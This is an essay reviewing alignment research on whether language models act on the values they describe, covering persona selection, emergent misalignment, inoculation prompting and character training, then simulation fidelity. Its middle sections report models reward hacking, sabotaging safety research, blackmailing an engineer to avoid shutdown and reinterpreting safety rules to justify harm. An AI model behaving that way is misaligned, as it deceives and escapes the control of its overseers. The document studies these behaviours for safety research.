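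People have long disputed the premise that a model will act on a concept it has learned. The dispute began with thought experiments that predate modern language models. In one of Yudkowsky's, you wish for your mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares, Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warned that a powerful AI would pursue a slightly wrong goal to its extreme.

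Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguishes between an AI understanding what people value, giving people a usable judgement of which outcomes are good, and caring about bringing those outcomes about. He agrees that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them. But he argues that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes nearly as well as an average person, and that MIRI had expected this to be hard. In a restatement a year later, he put more weight on behaviour, noting that language models usually do what a user means by an instruction, whereas the old stories were about systems that follow instructions literally.

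Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted a superintelligence could predict which outcomes people would approve of. He distinguishes an AI's predictions from its preferences, and thinks only the preferences are hard to shape. In his argument, the complexity of human values means that the preferences have a lot to get right. Bensinger added that the genie's poor grasp of language was never essential to the story, since a fluent genie would still need the right goals. He acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

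In the ledger example, the difference is between a model that says backdating is wrong and one that refuses to do it. A company could try using only the first kind, to judge whether an honest accountant would make the entries another model proposes. Critics of Barnett doubt that this would help much with alignment. One compared it to phoning a stranger to ask what is good, which is also easy to program and has never looked like a solution to alignment. Others answered that a stranger lacks the context and cannot keep up, whereas a model built into the system could examine every step.

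The comparison with a stranger misses what is useful about such a judge. A better objection is that if developers train the first model to satisfy the second, the judge's verdict becomes a reward, and the first model may learn to write false entries that the judge accepts. Soares made a related argument about judgement in general, that knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre is much easier than naming a goal that remains good when a powerful system pursues it as hard as it can. Barnett answered that GPT-4 could name such a goal nearly as well as ordinary people can. Soares did not think ordinary people could do it either, at least not directly.

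The two sides partly mean different things by "human values". Barnett means roughly what people say when asked about a case. Soares and Yudkowsky are more concerned with what people would endorse after much longer reflection, and with whether that would hold up under relentless optimisation. Language models have made values in Barnett's sense much easier to specify, and those are enough for a company that wants an honest ledger. Giving an AI system far more power requires something closer to what Soares and Yudkowsky mean, and good answers to everyday dilemmas are weak evidence of that.

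It is still unclear whether models act on the values they describe. One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not share them, since nobody had examined its motives. Another was willing to grant that current models care about people's wishes, but said the worry had always been about powerful systems, whose concern for those wishes would have to persist in new situations and under much stronger optimisation, without other goals interfering.

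*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a later essay, argues that language models are more likely to acquire the motives we intend because they learn what honesty and helpfulness are early in their development. Training can then build motives around those concepts, whereas natural selection could not point human motives at a concept like genetic fitness. The essay accepts that a model can know what honesty is without being moved by it. Experiments that train a character into a model can test whether early understanding makes the intended motives more likely.

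A fair test of the accountant would set knowledge of a rule against a motive to break it. The developer would first ask the model whether an accountant may backdate an invoice, then give it the ledger and a sales target that it can meet only by backdating an invoice.

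## What happens when the described character is trained into the model?

A developer can train the honest accountant into the model instead of describing the character in every prompt. The model then learns the character from thousands of examples, each of which carries information that nobody meant to include. For instance, an example in which the accountant fills a gap in the ledger with an invented entry teaches the model a way to balance books, but it also suggests that the accountant is dishonest.

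### The persona selection model

In what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a language model learned to simulate in pretraining. To predict the effect of training on a reply to a prompt, they ask what sort of character would give that reply. Training should make the Assistant more like that character, even in situations unrelated to the prompt. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, janus and Hubinger.

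A calculation with two possible characters shows how it works. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 99 per cent that the Assistant is a conscientious accountant and 1 per cent that it is a cheat. When a payment has no matching entry, the conscientious accountant invents one 1 per cent of the time, by mistake, and the cheat does so 50 per cent of the time. After training on one example with an invented entry, the odds are

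P(cheat) / P(conscientious) = (0.01 / 0.99) × (0.50 / 0.01) ≈ 0.51

The first example raises the cheat's probability from 1 to 34 per cent, and a second such example raises it to 96 per cent. If the cheat would lie to an auditor 60 per cent of the time and the conscientious accountant would do so 1 per cent of the time, the two examples together raise the probability of a lie from under 2 per cent to 58 per cent, although neither mentioned an auditor.

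Now suppose the prompt in each example asks for invented entries because a college needs a faulty ledger for an exam. The conscientious accountant would comply 90 per cent of the time and the cheat 95 per cent. Each example then multiplies the odds of the cheat by only 1.06, so after two examples the cheat's probability is still about 1 per cent.

Real training adjusts parameters step by step and does not apply Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues themselves think that treating all fine-tuning as conditioning is somewhat too strong for the evidence. The calculation can therefore help predict the direction of a change, but not its size. It still matters for practical training choices. For example, a company that wants its assistant to keep its instructions secret could train the assistant to say either that it doesn't know them or that it can't share them. Both replies keep the secret, but the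 first is a lie, so training on it should make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

### Insecure code

The best-known evidence dates from 2025, before the theory had its name. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which the assistant always answered coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. This spread from narrow to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

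*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from that study. Training on secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. This second control changed only the users' requests and kept the assistant's replies identical to the harmful ones. The persona selection model predicts this result, since someone who hides flaws in a customer's code is probably malicious, unlike someone who supplies them for a class.

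Dubiński and colleagues then trained models on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had a model judge the answers. Even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 about 2 per cent at most. But when they told the models to format their answers as a Python string, the rates rose to 25 per cent for GPT-4o and 43 per cent for GPT-4.1. With only 20 per cent insecure code, the rates were 22 and 31 per cent.

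The models learned roughly the character that fits the mixed data, an Assistant who is malicious around code. An Assistant who is honest everywhere, or malicious everywhere, would contradict those data. Further training on 10,000 good conversations nearly removed the problem, but the remaining misaligned answers were ten times as common with the coding prompt as without it. A developer who tests such a model only with ordinary questions would conclude that it is safe.

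The spread also has a less psychological explanation. According to work summarised in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a network can learn the narrow bad behaviour alone, but the general version fits the training data better for a change of the same size. The two explanations are compatible. A general change may be easy because pretraining has already given the network a representation of bad characters.

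### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting is a remedy based on the same idea as the control experiment with the security class. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and they leave it out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers to mathematics problems rewritten in Spanish, all in capital letters, and it learned to do both. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often wrote in capitals.

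When researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code training examples, the model still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. Telling the model that its code often contained subtle errors also reduced misaligned answers. A similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole during training. In the calculation above, the instruction brings the ratio between the two characters close to 1. To test their explanation, they taught a small model that Alice writes in capitals and Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on this association worked as inoculation only after this training.

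One of their results is harder to explain. Training on eccentric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also made models misaligned, and the prompt about an evil assistant reduced this too. Tan and colleagues propose that the model treats even these replies as a sign of ill intent. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Researchers can use the persona selection model to make predictions only if they can say in advance what a reply implies about its author, and few would have said that eccentric taste in music implies ill intent.

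The unwanted behaviour can also persist after training and reappear under some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all in a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31 per cent of the time. When the training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the rate fell close to zero in most runs. But it rose to nearly 100 per cent when the same instruction appeared in a later prompt, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often elicited the Hitler persona. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives suppressed behaviour more strongly the more closely the network's internal state resembles the one produced by the training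 prompt.

The risk is smaller when a model trains on its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, training GPT-4.1 on its own outputs reduced its misaligned replies to the original instruction from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent, and eliminated them for similar and opposite instructions. Other models benefited less consistently. A developer who inoculates the accountant has in effect specified two characters, and needs to know which prompts will produce the wrong one.

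### When the reward is wrong

Researchers chose the bad examples in these experiments, but a flawed reward can also produce them. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that had learned reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, on coding problems during reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues recount that the model then also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat, it cheated without becoming broadly misaligned.

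Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated this with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems and altered the tests so that correct code would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected outputs into its code, and its instructions hinted at these tricks. Once the model had learned to cheat, it did so almost every time. They then tested for other kinds of misbehaviour, for example by giving the model a chance to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

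Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. When the prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, the model cheated but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never cheated. This remedy, called inoculation, isn't fully reliable. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested.

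In the usual account of reward misspecification, a flawed reward makes an agent do its task badly, as in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations. These results suggest that it may also change the model's character. If a company rewards its AI accountant for matched entries, the accountant may learn to invent entries and also become the kind of accountant who lies to auditors. The reward never scored anything said to an auditor, so correcting how it scores entries would fix only part of the damage. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that later training on good examples might hide the rest.

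Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations used in training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered, and the gains persisted when testers put the model under pressure.

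### Stories about AI systems

An assistant is an AI, so stories and articles about AI systems may influence how the model predicts an assistant will behave. For example, when Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips", a standard example from writing about dangerous AI. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

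In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this influence by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only what the training text contained about AI. They added synthetic news articles, stories and research papers, making up about 1 per cent of the text, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in difficult situations. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

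| Training text | Misaligned choices in scenarios that the added documents covered | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The harm from bad examples is less clear. The models trained on ordinary text and on bad examples both chose badly about half the time, as they would if choosing at random between two options. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time and the one trained on ordinary text 34 per cent. The model trained on bad examples ended up better behaved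 than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply imitated their training text.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained the model on 230,000 of them between pretraining and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning. The good documents still improved the model's answers to Tice and colleagues' own questions and the bad ones still worsened them, but the effects were smaller. In realistic conversations, both kinds of document made the model behave somewhat better than no documents at all. When the model acted as an agent, the documents made no overall difference. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures may make alignment more prominent to the model, whichever way the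 stories end. The researchers used far less text than Tice and colleagues and introduced it later, so their results do not rule out a larger effect from pretraining.

Training on documents can even make a model more misaligned. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that cheated without having been trained on the documents. Other documents, which linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, changed the model's ethical reasoning as intended after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they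 can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and malice.

They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a related method has done better. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), inoculation at this intermediate stage reduced misaligned answers from 41 to 17 per cent on questions outside the area of the later harmful training. Inoculation prompting did about as well on those questions and better on questions inside that area.

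### Training a written character

Developers now write long descriptions of the character they want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes an assistant that is exceptionally helpful, honest, thoughtful and caring about the world, like a person who has good values and is very good at their job. Marks and colleagues regard the document as an attempt to create a new kind of AI character, because fiction offers few examples of traits such as comfort with being switched off.

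*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains this character into its models. The work began after Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests. This only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on replies that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

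A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, did at least as well with much less text. Claude drafted each reply and then revised it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. A model trained on the unrevised replies misbehaved 19 per cent of the time, so training on advice alone was not enough. One explanation, from the persona selection model, is that a refusal with good reasons fits fewer characters than a bare refusal, which a timid character might also give.

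Anthropic also trains its models on documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AI systems that act admirably. In one experiment, training on them reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, though that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. In one of the tests, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that part of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character.

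In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that explaining an assistant's preferences can change how a model generalises from them. They first trained two copies of an open Llama model on different documents. One set attributed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie to a concern for affordability, and the other attributed them to a fondness for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed these cheese preferences. The first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations were consistent with either value, so the documents determined which one each copy learned.

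Li and colleagues then applied the method to tests in which an agent learns that its company may replace it. Training on documents and then on example conversations cut misbehaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Training only on example conversations with written-out reasoning reduced the rates to 48 and 14 per cent. Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the description. When it contained only rules, one model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20 per cent of cases. Adding detailed subrules reduced this to 12 per cent, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2 per cent.

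*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes starting even earlier. A generator guided by a constitution writes short first-person reflections on ordinary documents, and developers insert these throughout the pretraining text. Post-training then only has to attach the assistant to a character the model has already learned.

A long description can still contain specification errors. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests in which principles from such documents conflict, such as being helpful and assuming good intentions. They found thousands of cases in which a specification contradicted itself or allowed more than one reading. Models from different companies resolved the conflicts differently, just as the AI accountant described as "careful" could choose either truth or obedience.

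### How closely models follow their descriptions

OpenAI publishes figures on how often its models comply with its own document, the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used models to help write 596 short test conversations covering the document's text-based rules, and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. The scores differ partly because the Model Spec changed after OpenAI had trained the older models. The test uses everyday questions without tricks, so the scores provide little evidence of how the models behave under pressure.

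Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high on adherence to the constitution in its automated audit. Results were more mixed in an independent test of agents, *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, which put 16 models in scenarios where each could do something its own maker's usage policy forbids. The rate of forbidden actions ranged from 2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for Grok 4.3, and nine models did something forbidden in most of their runs. Usage policies are written for customers, not to describe a character, so these are not purely failures of character training. But we would expect an accountant of good character to avoid most of what such policies prohibit.

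### Traces of characters inside the network

If post-training selects a character that already exists, the base model should contain traces of it, and researchers have found some. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues on persona vectors, patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Strengthening a pattern makes the model show more of the trait, and prompts and training data both act through these patterns. Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant axis", a direction in the network's activity with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful human professionals. Pushing the activity towards the other end makes the model stop identifying as an AI. The axis also exists in base models, where it seems to represent people who resemble the Assistant. Wang and colleagues found that, in emergently misaligned versions of GPT-4o, the feature with the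 most control over bad behaviour also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) adds behavioural evidence by showing that training on third-person stories about human characters can transfer their traits to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues warn that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case the evidence researchers find would make the theory look better supported than it is.

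### Is there anything besides the character?

Marks and colleagues are confident that the Assistant's character explains much of what an assistant does, but not that it explains everything. They describe a range of views, and what a developer would have to check before trusting the AI accountant depends on which view is right.

On one view, the model is like an operating system on which characters run. It has no goals of its own, so any goal in its output belongs to a character. If this is right, a developer who has made the accountant honest and confirmed that the model portrays the accountant competently has nothing else to worry about.

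On the opposite view, the model is an agent with its own goals and plays the Assistant only while that is useful. Supporters of this view often picture the model as a shoggoth, an alien monster wearing a friendly mask. The accountant's honesty would then not predict what the model does when it has a reason to drop the act. A variant replaces the monster with another human-like character, who plays the Assistant and may distort the role.

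An intermediate possibility is that post-training adds a simple mechanism for selecting characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob answers honestly and Alice never answers the question, so examining each character for dishonesty would not reveal that the system as a whole deceives its users. An AI accountant could similarly switch to a character who knows nothing about missing receipts whenever an awkward payment comes up.

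The behaviour of current models counts against both extreme views, that the model is a neutral engine and that it is a hidden agent playing a character. Given text outside the format of a conversation, post-trained models mostly continue it as base models do. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, treated a bare request for a poem about cats as part of a data file and completed the file. A hidden agent with stable goals would probably show them more often in such text. But post-training has changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Even outside a conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes the subject when it has to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, and when predicting a coin flip it favours the result that leads to a task the Assistant prefers. Supporters of the neutral-engine view can reply that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text, and supporters of the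 hidden-agent view can reply that the model has acquired preferences of its own.

The main argument for the neutral engine is that training tends to reuse what a network already has. Pretraining produces a flexible ability to portray people who pursue goals, and post-training mostly rewards things a helpful person could say, so adapting an existing character should be easier than building a new agent from nothing. But goal-directed behaviour does not need a character, since networks with no pretraining have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone.

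Which of these describes a language model depends partly on how much it learns in post-training. Marks and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on this. Guo and colleagues found that models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining text, which suggests that post-training mainly brings out existing abilities. Donoway and colleagues, however, found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

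### What more reinforcement learning may change

Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would teach models more new things, giving goals that belong to no character more chance to develop. They are less sure how it would affect the argument from reuse, which could plausibly weaken if developers trained models on tasks that are hard to do by adapting a character, such as reading industrial sensors or operating equipment in hundreds of factories. They did not notice the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an impression. Newer training text might counter these effects, because it contains many conversations with earlier assistants, which give each new model a ready-made character to adopt.

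Critics doubt that this will be enough. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that helpfulness and harmlessness are real features of the characters a model can play, and that a few examples can select for them. But it calls the theory incomplete for current systems and risky as a plan for superintelligent ones. A commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues asks what happens when reinforcement learning uses more computing power than pretraining, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, where that training comes to significantly affect the AI's goals.

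The experiments so far do not show whether a trained character survives reinforcement learning that rewards conflicting behavior. Kutasov and colleagues showed that it survives when the rewards favor harmlessness, which is the easy case. They say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where the rewards encourage it. In OpenAI's experiment, the reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers in mathematics, code and reasoning, and most of the effect of the documents disappeared.

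A more decisive test would train a written character into a language model, then reward it for a long time on tasks where it can cheat. If the persona selection model still holds, the language model should misbehave like a recognisable type of person, such as an accountant who fakes entries, lies to auditors and resents being checked. If the language model instead does whatever raises its score, and its behaviour elsewhere fits no such person, the reward has produced something that a description of a character cannot capture.

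## Do simulated agents act as the model says they would?

A developer who has described an honest accountant, or trained one into a model, could ask the model what that accountant would do with a payment that has no matching entry. This takes much less work than running the accountant on a year of ledgers and checking the results. But the model's prediction can differ from what it does when it acts as the accountant.

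### The trust game

In the trust game, a two-player economic experiment, the first player receives ten dollars and chooses how much to send to the second. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends all ten dollars and the second returns half of the thirty, both end up with fifteen. If the second player keeps everything, the first has nothing, so the amount sent measures trust.

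Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, used the game to compare what three open models said about groups of people with how the same models played members of those groups. They described 50 people by age, education, political views, openness to experience and other attributes, and had each model play each person as the first player. Separately, they asked the model in three ways how each attribute affects trust. In two of them, the model ranked groups (such as age groups) from most to least trusting, once without any mention of the game and once after being told its rules. In the third, it estimated how many dollars each group would send on average and how much the amounts would vary.

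The table shows how well the stated order of the groups matched their order in the simulated games. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Each figure is the median over nine attributes.

| Question to the model | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the groups by trust, without the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
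| Rank the groups by trust, with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Estimate the dollars each group sends | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the rules did not help, and made two of the models less consistent. Results also varied widely between attributes, which the medians don't show. All three models put the levels of openness in the right order but got education partly backwards. When Llama 70B ranked age groups by trust without the game, the order was the exact reverse of the one in its own play, but its dollar estimates put the groups in the right order. Chance probably explains some of this, because with 50 people in four age groups, each group has only about a dozen.

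The models were worse at forecasting the size of the differences when they estimated dollars. In one example, a model forecast that extremely liberal people would send $6.50 on average and extremely conservative people $3.50, which implied that political views account for 23 per cent of the variation in the amounts sent. For openness, the implied share was about 55 percentage points too high in all three models. A researcher who relied on these forecasts would expect much larger differences between groups than the simulation produced.

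Mannekote and colleagues tried to close the gap by putting the model's own ranking into the prompt before it played. This raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 8B, but lowered it from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. When they imposed slightly altered rankings, the correlation between the imposed ranking and the simulated play was only 0.30 for Llama 70B, 0.08 for Gemma and −0.14 for Llama 8B. So someone who wants to simulate a society where the old are more trusting than the young can't count on getting one by writing this into the prompt.

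To test forecasts about individuals, Mannekote and colleagues had the models play six rounds against a partner who never returned more than a fixed sum of one, three or five dollars. The average gap between the forecast and the amount sent generally grew with each round. This is partly expected, because the simulated player sees what happened in earlier rounds, while the forecast relies on a description of the partner. But some forecasts made little sense in themselves. One simulated player, a 25-year-old from Arkansas, faced the partner who returned up to five dollars. Sending two dollars would have earned him a profit of three each time, yet the model forecast that he would send nothing in four of the six rounds. The reason it generated for round four was that he had not yet received any money back, although the text just before it stated that the partner always returned five dollars.

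The experiment compares the models' forecasts only with their own simulated games, so it cannot show which are closer to how people play. The models also date from 2024, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length may be more consistent.

A similar gap appears in fiction. *ANIMASK* (2026) interviewed characters in simulated stories about themselves, then compared their decisions with those the model made without the characters' descriptions. Across 546 observations, the accuracy of a character's self-description was almost unrelated to how much the description changed its decisions, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.09. One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, yet she chose caution when the situation called for force. The model made the same choice without her description. Simpler tests of role play, which lack this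 comparison, can make a character seem faithful to its description when the model would have made the same choice without it.

### Stated and sampled distributions

A user can ask the model to forecast whether Maria will point out the mistake on her bill, count how often the enacted Maria does so, or read the probability the network gives to the token for "speaks up". The last two methods should agree, because sampling draws from the token probabilities. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) confirms that they match closely on survey questions with fixed options. The important difference is between the distribution a model states and the one it samples from.

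Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared these methods in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, using questions about politics, values and books. The models had to reproduce the answers of groups such as Democrats or women. Besides stated percentages and token probabilities, they tested an intermediate method in which the model lists 30 answers in a single reply. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers. An even split over the options scores 0.363.

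| Model | Stated percentages | List of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Token probabilities did worse than assuming an even split, because they put nearly all the weight on one or two answers. A correction that spread out GPT-4's probabilities reduced its error to 0.273, so they contained useful information, but the same correction barely helped Llama. Some of the lists' error comes from their being short, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

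On two of the three sets of questions, Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate how each group had answered. GPT-4's stated percentages were more accurate than the people's estimates, with an error of 0.204 against 0.250. That is a modest standard because, as the researchers point out, nobody would base a social survey on people's guesses about each other's opinions.

Later comparisons mostly agree. In an appendix to SimBench, Hu and colleagues report that stated percentages scored higher than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model they checked, and that the token probabilities often scored far below an even split. Base models did reasonably well with token probabilities. *CogGym* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated distributions were closer to people's responses than ten runs of the model were in the vast majority of experiments.

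There are two exceptions. Huang and colleagues found that models trained on behavioural data usually do better when sampled. Centaur, for example, ranked second when they sampled its answers but last when they asked it to state the distribution. The other exception is that simulated classes predicted the difficulty of school mathematics questions much better than direct estimates did. The method may also matter less when a researcher wants only the most likely answer for each person. Wang and colleagues found the same main patterns whether they told the model to immerse itself in a respondent or to predict the respondent's choice.

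### Why tuned models sample badly

The problem also arises when the prompt gives the correct distribution, so models' limited knowledge of people cannot be its only cause. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent. It answered A in all 200 calls, but gave the correct percentages when they asked it to describe the distribution instead. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it gave 37 about half the time.

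Raising the temperature to make the choices more random cannot repair this. Before sampling, the network gives each option a score. If the scores of the top two options differ by g, the odds between them at temperature T are

e^(g/T)

On some tasks, the gap g was over 14. A gap of 14 gives odds of over a million to one at the normal temperature of 1, and about 1,100 to one at 2, the highest setting available. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

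Post-training makes the problem worse. In three model families, the average distance from the requested distribution was about 0.20 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the post-trained ones. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released the model at every stage, the distance grew at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further pretraining, mostly on code, did not increase the distance for a Qwen model.

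A likely explanation is that post-training usually scores replies one at a time. To sample correctly, a model has to give the less likely answer in the right share of cases, which can't be judged from a single reply. A stated distribution is a single reply that can be right or wrong, and tuned models have learned to produce replies of that kind. Base models learn to match how often each continuation occurs, so their token probabilities are more informative. Centaur's training on individual choices probably has the same effect.

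This failure affects real surveys. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 American opinion questions as people described by six demographic details. When they repeated a question 50 times to the same simulated person, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 per cent of the combinations of person and question. Six details fit millions of people who disagree with each other, so the answers should have varied more, even though one real person's might not. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real distribution. When asked once for the whole distribution, GPT-4o was off by 0.22.

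Better prompts did little when they asked for one answer at a time. Jang and colleagues tried naming the bias, giving feedback and having the model work through a random procedure step by step. The last method fails because the random number it relies on isn't random. On their test distributions, the average error was at least 0.43 for every prompt that asked for one answer at a time, and 0.03 for the two that asked for the whole distribution. On the survey questions, varying the wording and the order of the options between calls reduced the error by 21 per cent.

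Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, changed the training instead. They draw a group of answers to the same prompt and reward each answer x by

2(q(x) − p(x))

where q(x) is the share that x should have and p(x) is its share among the other answers in the group. If A should appear 70 per cent of the time but makes up 90 per cent of the other answers, another A earns −0.4 and a B earns +0.4. For a coin that should land heads 0.5 per cent of the time, a small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 68 per cent before this training and 4 per cent after it. That is still eight times too high, but the training also improved sampling from types of distribution the model had not practised on.

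As a simpler workaround, Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for percentages and drawing the answers with an ordinary random-number generator. This works for one question at a time, but it can lose the connections between a person's answers. In the earlier example, 62 per cent of people who fit Maria's description would speak up in the restaurant, and 25 per cent would keep a faulty kettle rather than return it. Drawing the two answers separately makes 15.5 per cent of the simulated people do both. The correct figure is 9.2 per cent, because people who keep faulty kettles are mostly avoiders, who seldom speak up. To preserve the connection, the user has to ask for the second percentage separately for each possible first answer, which soon becomes impractical in a long simulation.

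### Charles Darwin and the aether

People also question simulated characters to find out what the model itself treats as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the answers reveal this. They had Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller Qwen model play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they assembled 120 false claims that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. They compared these with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

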